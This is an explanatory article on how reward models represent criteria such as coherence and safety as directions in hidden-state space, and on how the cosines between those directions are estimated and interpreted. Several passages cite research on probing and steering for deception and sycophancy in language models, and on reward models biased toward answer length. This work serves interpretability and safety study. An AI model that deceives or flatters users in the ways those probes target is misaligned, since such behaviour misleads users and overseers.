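# Angles between reward directions: measuring whether objectives such as coherence and safety reinforce or conflict

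## Reward models, hidden states and directions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers take a language model that has already learned to continue text, have it write responses to prompts, score each response, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores stand in for human preference and come from a second program, the reward model. A good response has to be helpful, correct, safe and coherent. Inside a reward model, a criterion like these often corresponds to a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. The angle between two such directions indicates whether a change that raises the score on one criterion will raise, lower or not affect the score on the other.

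### From text to hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer makes two additions to each vector. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part transforms the vector at each token separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line:

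h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ), the vector after layer ℓ, is called the token's hidden state at that layer. The last hidden state is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. The open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a token's hidden state depends only on the input up to that point. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position therefore has access to the whole input. Reward models compute their score from the hidden state at that position.

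### Learning a score from pairs

To make a reward model, developers usually start from a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put a much smaller one in its place. This reward head computes

r = w·h + b

where h is the final hidden state at the last token, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The score r rises as h moves along w, which makes w the reward direction. Since h is itself a sum over layers, r splits exactly into one contribution per layer, and Nadaf builds a whole set of analysis tools on that fact.

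The numbers in w come from comparisons. Annotators (or another language model) look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training rule from a 1952 model by the statisticians Bradley and Terry, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item wins more often. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 is

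P = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over many pairs. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives a predicted probability of 0.82 for the human choice and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the scores toward the correct order much more strongly.

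The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the scores have no fixed zero. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

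With a linear head, the difference in scores is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). The bias b drops out, so the comparisons shape w only through differences between paired hidden states. The data don't constrain w along directions in which those pairs never differ. If the pairs differ in some irrelevant way that happens to go with the preferred answer, w will pick that up too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) raises this second problem, noting that the language model's hidden states already encode signals unrelated to preference, which the reward model may inherit and amplify.

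### ArmoRM, a head with nineteen rows

A head with a single weight vector w returns one score, and a reader can't tell from that score whether the response was rewarded for being correct or for being long. A multi-objective head has one row of weights per criterion, so it returns several scores for the same hidden state. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM), whose head has nineteen rows.

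They froze the layers of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted only the new rows, using ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. For each criterion, linear regression found the weights that brought w·h as close as possible to the ratings, which were rescaled to between 0 and 1. Five of the criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) come from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Another five come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Five concern computer code, and three are overall quality scores. Safety comes from BeaverTails, which labels each response as either safe or unsafe.

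ArmoRM's coherence and safety rows come from separate regressions on different texts, because HelpSteer responses have no safety labels and BeaverTails responses have no coherence ratings. The angle between the two rows therefore reflects differences between the datasets as well as between the concepts.

ArmoRM combines its nineteen scores into one using a gate, a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and returns nineteen non-negative weights adding up to 1. The weights depend on the prompt because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe answer, but hardly matters on a maths problem. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so before weighting the scores they subtract from each one the multiple of the verbosity score that brings this correlation to zero on a reference dataset.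 They then trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept the rows fixed. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose layers it reuses.

The developers' post about the model (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) includes a worked example. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a list of nine words, one of them repeated.

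| Criterion | Human rating (0 to 4) | ArmoRM's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

The predictions are decent, but the weights are strange. The largest, 0.20, is on code complexity, even though the question is about vocabulary. Verbosity has a weight of −0.11, which only the verbosity correction could have made negative. Even when a row has a clear label, the gate may not use that label as a person would.

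For a fixed prompt, the gate's weights are constants, so the final score is again linear in the response's hidden state. Its direction is the weighted sum of the corrected rows. ArmoRM therefore has nineteen fixed directions, which it combines with different weights for each prompt. Few models have directions that can be read directly from their parameters. An ordinary language model has no reward head, so researchers have to estimate the directions from its hidden states.

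### Two meanings of coherence

ArmoRM's coherence row uses the definition that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave their roughly 200 annotators in *HelpSteer*. A coherent response is clear and self-consistent, has logic a reader can follow, and does not repeat itself. The scale runs from 0, for text with no discernible meaning, to 4. In one example from the guidelines, a prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light, and a response that only copies the passage's opening sentence scores 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness. Clear instructions for doing something dangerous would also score 4 for coherence. The definition therefore does not tie coherence to safety in either direction, and any relation between them has to come from the data or the model.

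Ratings of this kind are also hard to learn from. In *HelpSteer2*, a later dataset with responses from stronger models, the average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room for differences between responses. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness.

"Coherence" has a different meaning in steering experiments, where researchers add a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs to change its behaviour. Too large a vector can make the output unreadable, and "coherence" here means that the text stays readable. Researchers often estimate it automatically with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. *HelpSteer* also treated lower perplexity as a sign of higher coherence, after checking that the measuring model could nearly always distinguish an original text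 from a shuffled copy. But a steered model may well produce fluent sentences that contradict one another, and an annotator following the HelpSteer guidelines would rate that text poorly even though it is readable.

### What an angle says about a score

Take two reward directions, w₁ for coherence and w₂ for safety. The norm of a vector, written |w|, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that (3, 4) has norm 5. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both norms:

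cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine of the angle θ between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, so θ is about 16 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions θ is still an ordinary angle, because any two directions lie in a common plane and θ is the angle between them in that plane.

Now move the hidden state a distance s in the coherence direction. To keep the distance and the direction apart, let w₁ have length 1. The hidden state becomes h + s·w₁, and the safety score changes by

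[w₂·(h + s·w₁) + b₂] − [w₂·h + b₂] = s (w₂·w₁) = s |w₂| cos θ

The starting point h and b₂ cancel, so the change depends only on the length of the step, the length of the safety vector and the cosine. The cosine alone determines its sign.

In a two-dimensional example, let the coherence direction be (1, 0) and let the safety vector have length 2. A step of length 3 along the coherence direction raises the coherence score by 3, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

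| Angle | Safety vector | Cosine | Change in coherence | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | 0.5 | +3 | +3 |
| 90° | (0, 2) | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 120° | (−1, 1.73) | −0.5 | +3 | −3 |

One can check the last row by hand. If h starts at (2, 1), the safety score without b₂ is −2 + 1.73 = −0.27. The step moves h to (5, 1), where the score is −5 + 1.73 = −3.27.

The effect has the same sign whichever direction one steps along, but its size differs. At 120 degrees, a step of length 3 along the safety direction lowers coherence by only 1.5, because the coherence vector is half as long as the safety vector. The angle alone therefore determines whether the other score rises or falls, but the size of the change also depends on the vectors' norms.

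The identity covers only a step straight along w₁, which raises coherence the most per unit of distance, though many other directions also raise it. It is also exact only at the head. Nadaf stresses that the layers before the head are not linear, so a vector added at a middle layer may change before it gets there. Finally, hidden states are computed from text, and the algebra does not guarantee that any actual response has the hidden state h + s·w₁.

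### Why the interaction matters

Training needs a single number to increase, and developers usually get one by adding criteria together. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues squash them like this:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The weights were chosen because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, and the weighted sum was then used to train language models. With a linear head, this sum is also a score, with direction 0.65 w_helpfulness + 0.8 w_correctness + 0.45 w_coherence, so the identity applies to it too.

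Safety does not appear in that formula. To the extent that training amounts to a step along the summed direction, its effect on a safety score depends entirely on the angle between that direction and the safety direction. The reward models from *HelpSteer2* did well on RewardBench's safety pairs (91.5 per cent for the larger model), although the dataset does not focus on safety. Wang and colleagues suggest an implicit association between helpful and safe responses. A positive cosine would express such an association, but they did not measure one.

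Moving along a weighted sum of directions can lower a criterion's score even if that criterion has a positive weight. Suppose the coherence and safety directions have length 1, are 120 degrees apart, and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Moving along their weighted sum changes the safety score in proportion to 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 = −0.2, so the score falls.

When criteria conflict, there may be several defensible outcomes and no single best one. Imagine four versions of a language model with average scores for coherence and safety of (9, 3), (7, 7), (4, 8) and (6, 6). The (6, 6) version is a bad choice because (7, 7) is better on both criteria. Switching between any two of the other three raises one score and lowers the other. Those three form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The weights in the sum determine which point on the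 frontier training targets.

Conflict between objectives already appears in reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained separate small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, and both together. In one of their examples, a user asks for an email address. The harmlessness model scores a refusal higher, treating the request as a breach of privacy, while the helpfulness model scores the informative answer higher. The model trained on both also scores the informative answer above the refusal, but gives it a lower score than the helpfulness model does. Across their evaluations, the jointly trained models frequently did worse than those trained on a single objective.

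## How a direction for one criterion is found

Researchers have several methods for finding a criterion's direction, and two methods can return quite different directions for the same criterion.

### A row of the head

The simplest method is to use a criterion's row of weights in a multi-objective head as its direction, such as the coherence row in ArmoRM. This requires no new text, although the row depends on the texts and ratings used to train it.

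Skywork's head has one row, so it gives only a direction for overall preference. Some of Nadaf's analyses also use a single direction for ArmoRM, which the software gets by averaging the nineteen rows. This average is an approximation because the gate changes the effective direction from prompt to prompt. The software keeps the rows separate when comparing criteria.

### The mean difference over contrastive pairs

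A contrastive pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one better than the other on a chosen criterion. Researchers run both responses through the model, record a hidden state for each at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract the worse response's hidden state from the better one's. They average these differences over N pairs and scale the result to length 1:

d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), direction = d / |d|

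Suppose three pairs differ by (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −2). The average is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). Subtraction removes whatever the two responses in a pair share, such as the topic of the prompt, and averaging shrinks whatever varies at random between pairs. But anything that regularly accompanies the better response remains in the direction, as it does when a reward head learns from pairs.

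The method also works on single sentences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five personality traits and takes the hidden states from the last token. Nadaf applies the same formula at the final layer of reward models, which gives directions for criteria that have no row of their own.

A row w of the head determines how the score changes when the hidden state moves, while the mean difference d is the average movement from worse responses to better ones. If d is not rescaled and comes from the hidden states that enter the head, w·d is exactly the average score difference over the pairs. With a safety row and coherence pairs, for example, w·d is how much higher the more coherent responses score on safety, on average.

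### The weights of a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. A logistic-regression probe takes hidden states with labels (better or worse on the criterion) and finds the weights w and bias b for which

P(better) = σ(w·h + b)

best matches the labels. The vector w, scaled to length 1, is the direction, and it stands at a right angle to the boundary between the two classes. The resemblance to the Bradley-Terry rule is no accident. Training a reward head while the layers below stay frozen amounts to logistic regression on the differences between paired hidden states.

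In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes like this for honesty and compassion. For each trait, they had the model respond to 50 scenarios under two kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), one asking for good behaviour and one malicious. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each response.

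The mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, whereas logistic regression uses every training point. This matters when hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the class centres differ by (3, 1), and within each class the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The mean difference points mostly along the first coordinate, where the classes overlap almost completely. A good classifier would rely on the second. The whitened mean difference makes this correction explicitly:

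C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class centres, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary within a class. If the coordinates vary independently, multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each coordinate of the mean difference (3, 1) by its variance (100 and 1). The result is (0.03, 1), about 70 degrees from (3, 1). When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression with plenty of data gives this whitened direction. Researchers usually penalize large weights, though, and a heavy penalty keeps the result closer to the plain mean difference.

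Researchers also tend to standardise hidden states before they fit a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The probe's weights then apply to the rescaled coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives the correction, which is to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation. The resulting probe produces identical scores on the raw hidden states. In the example above, standardised weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 1). Without this step, a cosine between the probe's weights and a mean difference would compare vectors from two different coordinate systems.

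### The gradient of a score

The gradient of a score with respect to the hidden state h gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of h. It points in the direction of steepest increase for a particular response, so computing it requires both a trained scorer and a response. For a linear head, the gradient is w everywhere, so this method returns the row again.

Nadaf notes, however, that these models normalise the last hidden state before the head reads it. In Llama models, the normalisation divides h by the root mean square of its n entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let u be w with each entry multiplied by its gain. The score is then √n (u·h)/|h| + b, and its gradient is

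∇r = (√n / |h|) [u − (u·h / |h|²) h]

The subtraction removes the part of u that lies along h, because making h longer does not change the score. For u = (1, 0) and h = (1, 1), the result is (0.5, −0.5), which is 45 degrees from u. If h is at a right angle to u, the gradient points along u. The gradient therefore varies with h from one response to the next, and it varies further at earlier layers because it also passes back through the layers in between. To get a single direction, researchers have to average the gradient over many responses.

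Numerical scores can also replace better-or-worse labels. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) starts from a small set of recorded runs, each with a reward. Ordinary contrastive steering is the special case in which half the runs have a reward of +1 and the other half −1.

### Differences between models' parameters

Developers can also find a direction in a model's parameters. They fine-tune two copies of the model toward different behaviour, such as safe and unsafe responses, and subtract one copy's parameters from the other's. Researchers who work with preference vectors compare these differences with each other. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the difference is a list of 8 billion numbers, while a hidden-state direction in the same model may have 4,096. A cosine is defined only for two vectors in the same space, so it can't be used to compare a parameter difference with any of the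 directions above.

What researchers can compare is the effect of different methods on hidden states. *Steering Geometry* (2026) does this for steering methods with very different internal workings. It defines each method's direction for a value as the average shift that the method causes in the hidden states at a given layer:

v = average over prompts of (h_steered − h_original)

The same method could in principle convert a parameter difference into a vector in hidden-state space, by running the same texts through both models. The vector would describe the effect of the parameter change at one layer, and it would depend on the texts.

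### How far the methods agree

Herbster and colleagues compared their probe directions with mean differences from the same data. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a different behaviour in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave models contradictory formatting and style instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, and looked for a direction that separates cases where the model followed the system prompt from those where it followed the user. The table gives cosines averaged over layers, and the values from Balp-Straffon and colleagues are absolute.

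| Work | Model and behaviour | Directions compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | Mean difference, logistic regression | 0.99 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | Mean difference, logistic regression | 0.98 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | Mean difference, logistic regression | 0.94 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | Mean difference, logistic regression | 0.80 |
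| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, system or user | Mean difference, logistic regression | 0.07 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, system or user | Mean difference, whitened mean difference | 0.02 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, system or user | Logistic regression, whitened mean difference | 0.30 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, and 0.80 to 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement for honesty in Qwen to overlap between the honest and dishonest hidden states. When the classes overlap, training rotates the classifier's boundary to classify more examples correctly, and the classifier's direction moves away from the line between the class centres.

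In the experiments of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the methods produced almost unrelated directions, yet all of them separated the two outcomes. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the whitened mean difference. Differences in the data probably explain part of the contrast with Herbster's results. Herbster's two classes contain the same scenarios, so the scenarios' effects cancel when one class mean is subtracted from the other. Balp-Straffon's classes mix 41 kinds of conflict in different proportions, so the difference between their means also reflects differences between kinds of conflict. A classifier given only the kind of conflict, its direction and the wording styles already reached 0.80.

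Agreement between a mean difference and a head is also modest. Nadaf's helpfulness direction, estimated from pairs, had a cosine of 0.29 with Skywork's head weights and 0.08 with the average of ArmoRM's rows. A perfect match isn't expected, because neither of those vectors represents helpfulness alone.

Vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares mean differences with vectors optimised directly to change the model's behaviour. On three models, the cosines between the two kinds of vector were at most 0.04 in absolute value, but both kinds worked about equally well.

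Sampling noise can also change the estimated direction. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated a sentiment direction twice from different halves of the same dataset, with about 30 pairs in each half. For last-token hidden states in four models, the average cosine between the two estimates was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language. In one model, the two Yoruba estimates had a cosine of 0.10, while a probe at the same layer was right 62.5 per cent of the time. Better-than-chance accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier's direction would be the same on new data. Mean differences were more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method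 that the team could compare, although they tried only one setting for the probe's penalty.

These cosines also depend on a sign convention. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) pointed each of their five probe directions toward its behaviour before computing cosines. If one direction pointed from safe to unsafe and another from incoherent to coherent, an apparent conflict could come from the labelling alone.

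### How the choice of pairs creates agreement

The same estimator can produce nearly orthogonal directions when it is applied to different kinds of pairs. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* includes two mean-difference directions for the same behaviour, each built from a different kind of pair. Their cosine was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B.

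A pair design that makes different criteria look alike is the more worrying error when researchers want to know whether two criteria conflict. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. It uses workplace scenarios tagged with values from a list of 21 organisational values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation, and most scenarios have several tags. In its all-values pairs, one response comes from a prompt that asks the model to uphold all the tagged values, and the other from a prompt that asks it to disregard them all. The direction for a value is the mean difference over pairs with that tag.

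The 21 directions were very similar. The mean cosine between them was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5-mini, and no two had a cosine below 0.7. Each also had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with a general direction from violating to complying.

A simple model shows why. Suppose every value's mean difference consists of a shared compliance part of length a and a part of length 1 that is specific to the value, with all the parts at right angles to each other. The cosine between two values is then

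a² / (a² + 1)

If the shared part of each estimated direction is four times as long as the specific part, the cosine between the two directions is 16/17, or about 0.94. Without the shared part, it would be 0. Two unrelated criteria can therefore have estimated directions that nearly coincide.

All-values pairs tend to give the directions for different values a shared component, because every pair contrasts obedience with disobedience and a pair tagged with several values enters the average for each of them. Mittal and colleagues also generated scenarios about one value at a time, which removes the shared tags but keeps the contrast between complying and violating. The resulting directions still aligned with the general compliance direction, so reusing pairs can't fully explain the shared component.

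Value-Isolating Activation Steering (VIAS) contrasts two responses to prompts that both ask for compliance. The first prompt lists all the scenario's values, and the second leaves out a single target value. A second language model judges the responses, and a pair counts only if the first response follows the target value, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values. Because both responses are mostly compliant, much of the general compliance signal cancels in the subtraction.

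| Model | Mean cosine, all-values pairs | Mean absolute cosine, value-isolating pairs | Value-isolating pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | 384 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 803 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 753 |

The absolute values matter here because large positive and negative cosines cancel each other in an ordinary mean. In Phi, this cancellation produced a mean cosine of 0.05, which could be mistaken for independence.

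Some of the drop may come from noise. Qwen's 384 pairs amount to about 18 per value, and independent errors in two estimated directions tend to push their cosine toward zero. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that they lack controls with matched amounts of data. The number of pairs can't explain everything, since Phi and Mistral kept similar numbers of pairs but had very different results. Leaving a value out of the prompt may also change how the model treats the others, so the new directions aren't perfectly isolated.

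If the better response in most pairs is both clearer and safer, the directions for coherence and safety will share whatever separates good responses from bad ones in general. To isolate coherence, researchers need pairs in which the two responses differ in clarity but match in safety. Some pairs should contain two unsafe responses, such as clear and muddled versions of the same dangerous instructions.

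### Layer and token position

The direction for a criterion can change from one layer to the next. Bajwa and Poesio looked for the layer of Llama-3.1-8B at which a mean-difference probe best detected each of three behaviours. They chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and layer 20 for recognising that a situation is high-stakes. Steering had the most effect on the model's own judgement of a transcript at layers 11 to 15 for deception, and at earlier layers, 6 to 10, for the other two.

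If coherence is easiest to detect at layer 12 and safety at layer 20, the cosine between their directions has no clear meaning, even though both have 4,096 entries. Researchers have to compare the directions at a common layer, where at least one may be harder to detect. In a reward model, the final layer is the natural choice because the reward head operates on its output.

The best token position to use also depends on where the relevant information is. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options for the same trait: the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the last token of the prompt. Bajwa and Poesio measured the effect of position with AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance). On new conversations, mean-difference probes for high stakes scored 0.74 when they averaged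 over tokens and 0.69 when they used only the last one. For sycophancy, the last token did better, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.80 for the average. The sycophantic and honest replies followed the same template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

The choice of tokens can also reveal the label. In the deception data, the system prompt states whether the assistant is honest or deceptive, so a probe trained on hidden states from the prompt could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio therefore used hidden states only from the assistant's reply, which was identical in the honest and deceptive versions.

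### Length and other confounds

Better responses are often longer, and if the pairs differ in length, the mean difference will include length too. *Persona Non Grata* controls for this in advance by matching the sentences in each pair for length, topic and syntax. Said and colleagues instead checked for it afterwards, by estimating a length direction from texts above and below the median word count and rejecting any layer where its cosine with the sentiment direction had an absolute value of 0.15 or more. Without this check, they would have selected a layer for one model where the sentiment direction looked highly reproducible, with a cosine of 0.94 between halves of the data, but was nearly identical to the length direction, with a cosine of 0.997.

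Length is also a direction inside reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct answers to school maths questions, averaging 171 words, and had a language model rewrite them at greater length, to an average of 477 words. The mean difference between long and short versions, taken at the last token of the final layer, gave a length direction p of length 1. They then removed it from each hidden state:

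h_new = h − (p·h) p

This made the reward models choose the long and short versions of a correct answer at more similar rates. An older model had favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the original bias. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which suggests that a single direction may not fully describe some criteria.

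A shared length component can make two criteria appear to reinforce each other or conflict. Suppose the more coherent responses in one dataset are longer, while the safer responses in another are short refusals. If the first coordinate represents length, the directions might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) for coherence and (−0.6, 0, 0.8) for safety. Their cosine is −0.36, but removing the length coordinate makes it 0, so the apparent conflict comes entirely from length. Whether to remove length is a judgement call, because a response may need some length to be coherent.

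ArmoRM's verbosity correction raises the same issue because it subtracts a multiple of the verbosity row from each of the other rows. This generally changes the angles between those rows, including the angle between coherence and safety. Wang and colleagues chose the multiples to remove a correlation between scores, which does not make the corrected rows perpendicular to the verbosity row.

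## How two directions are compared

To interpret the cosine between two directions, one has to know what value unrelated directions would give.

### The chance level of a cosine

Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely, and rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the squared cosine averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean cosine is 0 and its standard deviation is

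1/√d

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, so a large cosine is weak evidence that two directions are related. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, so random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular and a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. ArmoRM's nineteen rows form 171 pairs, and if the rows were random, the largest absolute cosine among those pairs would typically be about 0.045.

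Hidden states vary much more along some axes than others, and estimated directions tend to follow the axes with the most variation, so real directions are not random in this sense. A rough correction replaces d with an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If 10 axes have a variance of 100 and the other 4,086 have a variance of 0.1, the effective number is about 20, and the standard deviation of a chance cosine rises to about 0.22. Researchers can also measure the chance level directly by randomly swapping "better" and "worse" within their contrastive pairs and recomputing both directions, repeating this many times.

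### The cut-offs in reward-lens

Nadaf's software labels two reward directions aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is within 0.2 of zero, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Cosines between these ranges are labeled by their sign, so 0.3 counts as aligned and −0.25 as in conflict. Applied as written, these rules make the limits at 0.5 and −0.3 redundant, because only the limits at ±0.2 affect the label.

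Nadaf gives no reason for these numbers, and the overlap expected between random vectors doesn't justify them. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations from zero. So "orthogonal" here can only mean that the overlap is small enough to ignore.

The size of the side effect is a better basis for a cut-off. If two rows have equal norm and a cosine of −0.19, raising coherence by 10 points lowers safety by 1.9. The software would classify this pair as orthogonal, but a developer might not accept the drop in safety.

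Noise in the estimates can also make an aligned pair look orthogonal. Suppose each direction, re-estimated from fresh data, has a cosine of only 0.4 with the original, which is in the range that Said and colleagues found for Yoruba. Independent errors would then shrink a true cosine of 0.5 to about 0.2. The strongest justification for the cut-offs would come from experiments that change models along directions with known cosines and record when the other criterion moves. Nadaf reports no such calibration, so the cut-offs are best read as a convention of the software.

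### Correlation between scores

A cosine takes no account of which hidden states actually occur. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states over a set of responses, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. A score r = w·h + b differs from its average by w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average hidden state. Squaring this and averaging over the responses gives the variance wᵀΣw, and the covariance of two scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂ by the same argument. The score correlation is therefore

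w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

If the coordinates all have the same variance and are uncorrelated, Σ cancels and the formula reduces to the cosine. Otherwise the score correlation and the cosine can differ greatly. Let w₁ = (1, 0) be the coherence direction and w₂ = (0, 1) the safety direction, and suppose both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.9. The cosine is 0, but the score correlation is 0.9. Responses in this dataset that score higher on coherence usually score higher on safety too, yet moving a hidden state along w₁ would not change its safety score.

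The cosine between two directions and the correlation between their scores can have opposite signs. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), and the two features have variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5. The cosine is then 0.71 and the correlation is −0.35. A step along w₁ raises both scores, but responses that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other.

The correlation also depends on whether responses are compared within a prompt or across prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not set a common zero for scores on different prompts, so a correlation over many prompts mixes real differences between responses with arbitrary differences between prompts. For models trained this way, Σ should be computed from differences between responses to the same prompt.

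Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, derive a link between two heads that also runs through the data. They train a single-score head on comparisons and a multi-objective head on ratings, with both reading the same hidden states. If r_s is the single score and r_m is the average of the attribute scores, they prove that

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε

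for constants c and ε. The sign of c depends on whether the attribute scores are higher, on average, for chosen responses than for rejected ones, and the angle between the heads' weights does not appear. The inequality by itself guarantees little, though. The proof assumes that hidden states have a limited length, which also limits the scores, so a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any c. It says something useful about a model only if ε is small.

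### How coordinates change the angle

The scores alone do not determine the angle between two reward directions. Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace every hidden state h with Ah and every weight vector w with A⁻ᵀw, the transposed inverse of A times w. All the scores stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

The angles generally do change. In this example, A multiplies the second coordinate of each hidden state by 10.

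| | Original coordinates | After A = diag(1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| w₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| A hidden state | (2, 3) | (2, 30) |
| Its two scores | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Cosine of w₁ and w₂ | 0.71 | 0.995 |

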